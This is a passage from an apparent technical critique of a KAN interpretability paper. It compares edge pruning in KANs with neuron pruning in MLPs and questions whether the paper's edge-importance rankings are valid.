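An ordinary network tolerated similar pruning. The paper removed hidden neurons from an MLP version of the model, ranking them either by the size of their activations on data or by the size of their weights. The table shows the rise in validation loss:

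| Share removed | KAN edges, by activity | MLP neurons, by activation | MLP neurons, by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.54 |

The KAN's small advantage may come from removing single edges in the KAN but whole neurons in the MLP. Removing a neuron takes out all of its connections, including any useful ones. Pruning single weights in the MLP would be a closer comparison.

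The difference between the two MLP columns is much larger. Ranking neurons by their outputs worked far better than ranking them by their parameters, just as edge outputs are a sounder basis for KAN scores than spline coefficients. The paper includes no test of pruning the KAN by coefficient size, so it does not show how large the difference would be for KANs.

The pruning test is also a weak check on the order of the important edges. With 25% of edges pruned, a ranking that put the least active quarter last and shuffled all the others would pass just as well.

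Across three seeds, between 88.25% and 88.43% of the edges counted as nonlinear, and about 0.45% were inactive. KANs trained on a different collection of text had nearly the same percentages, 88.4% and 0.44%. Because these percentages barely change with the training data, they can't show whether the same edges matter in each run. Even a perfectly repeatable edge ranking would not identify the important words in a text, because these edges receive internal signals that already combine information from many words.
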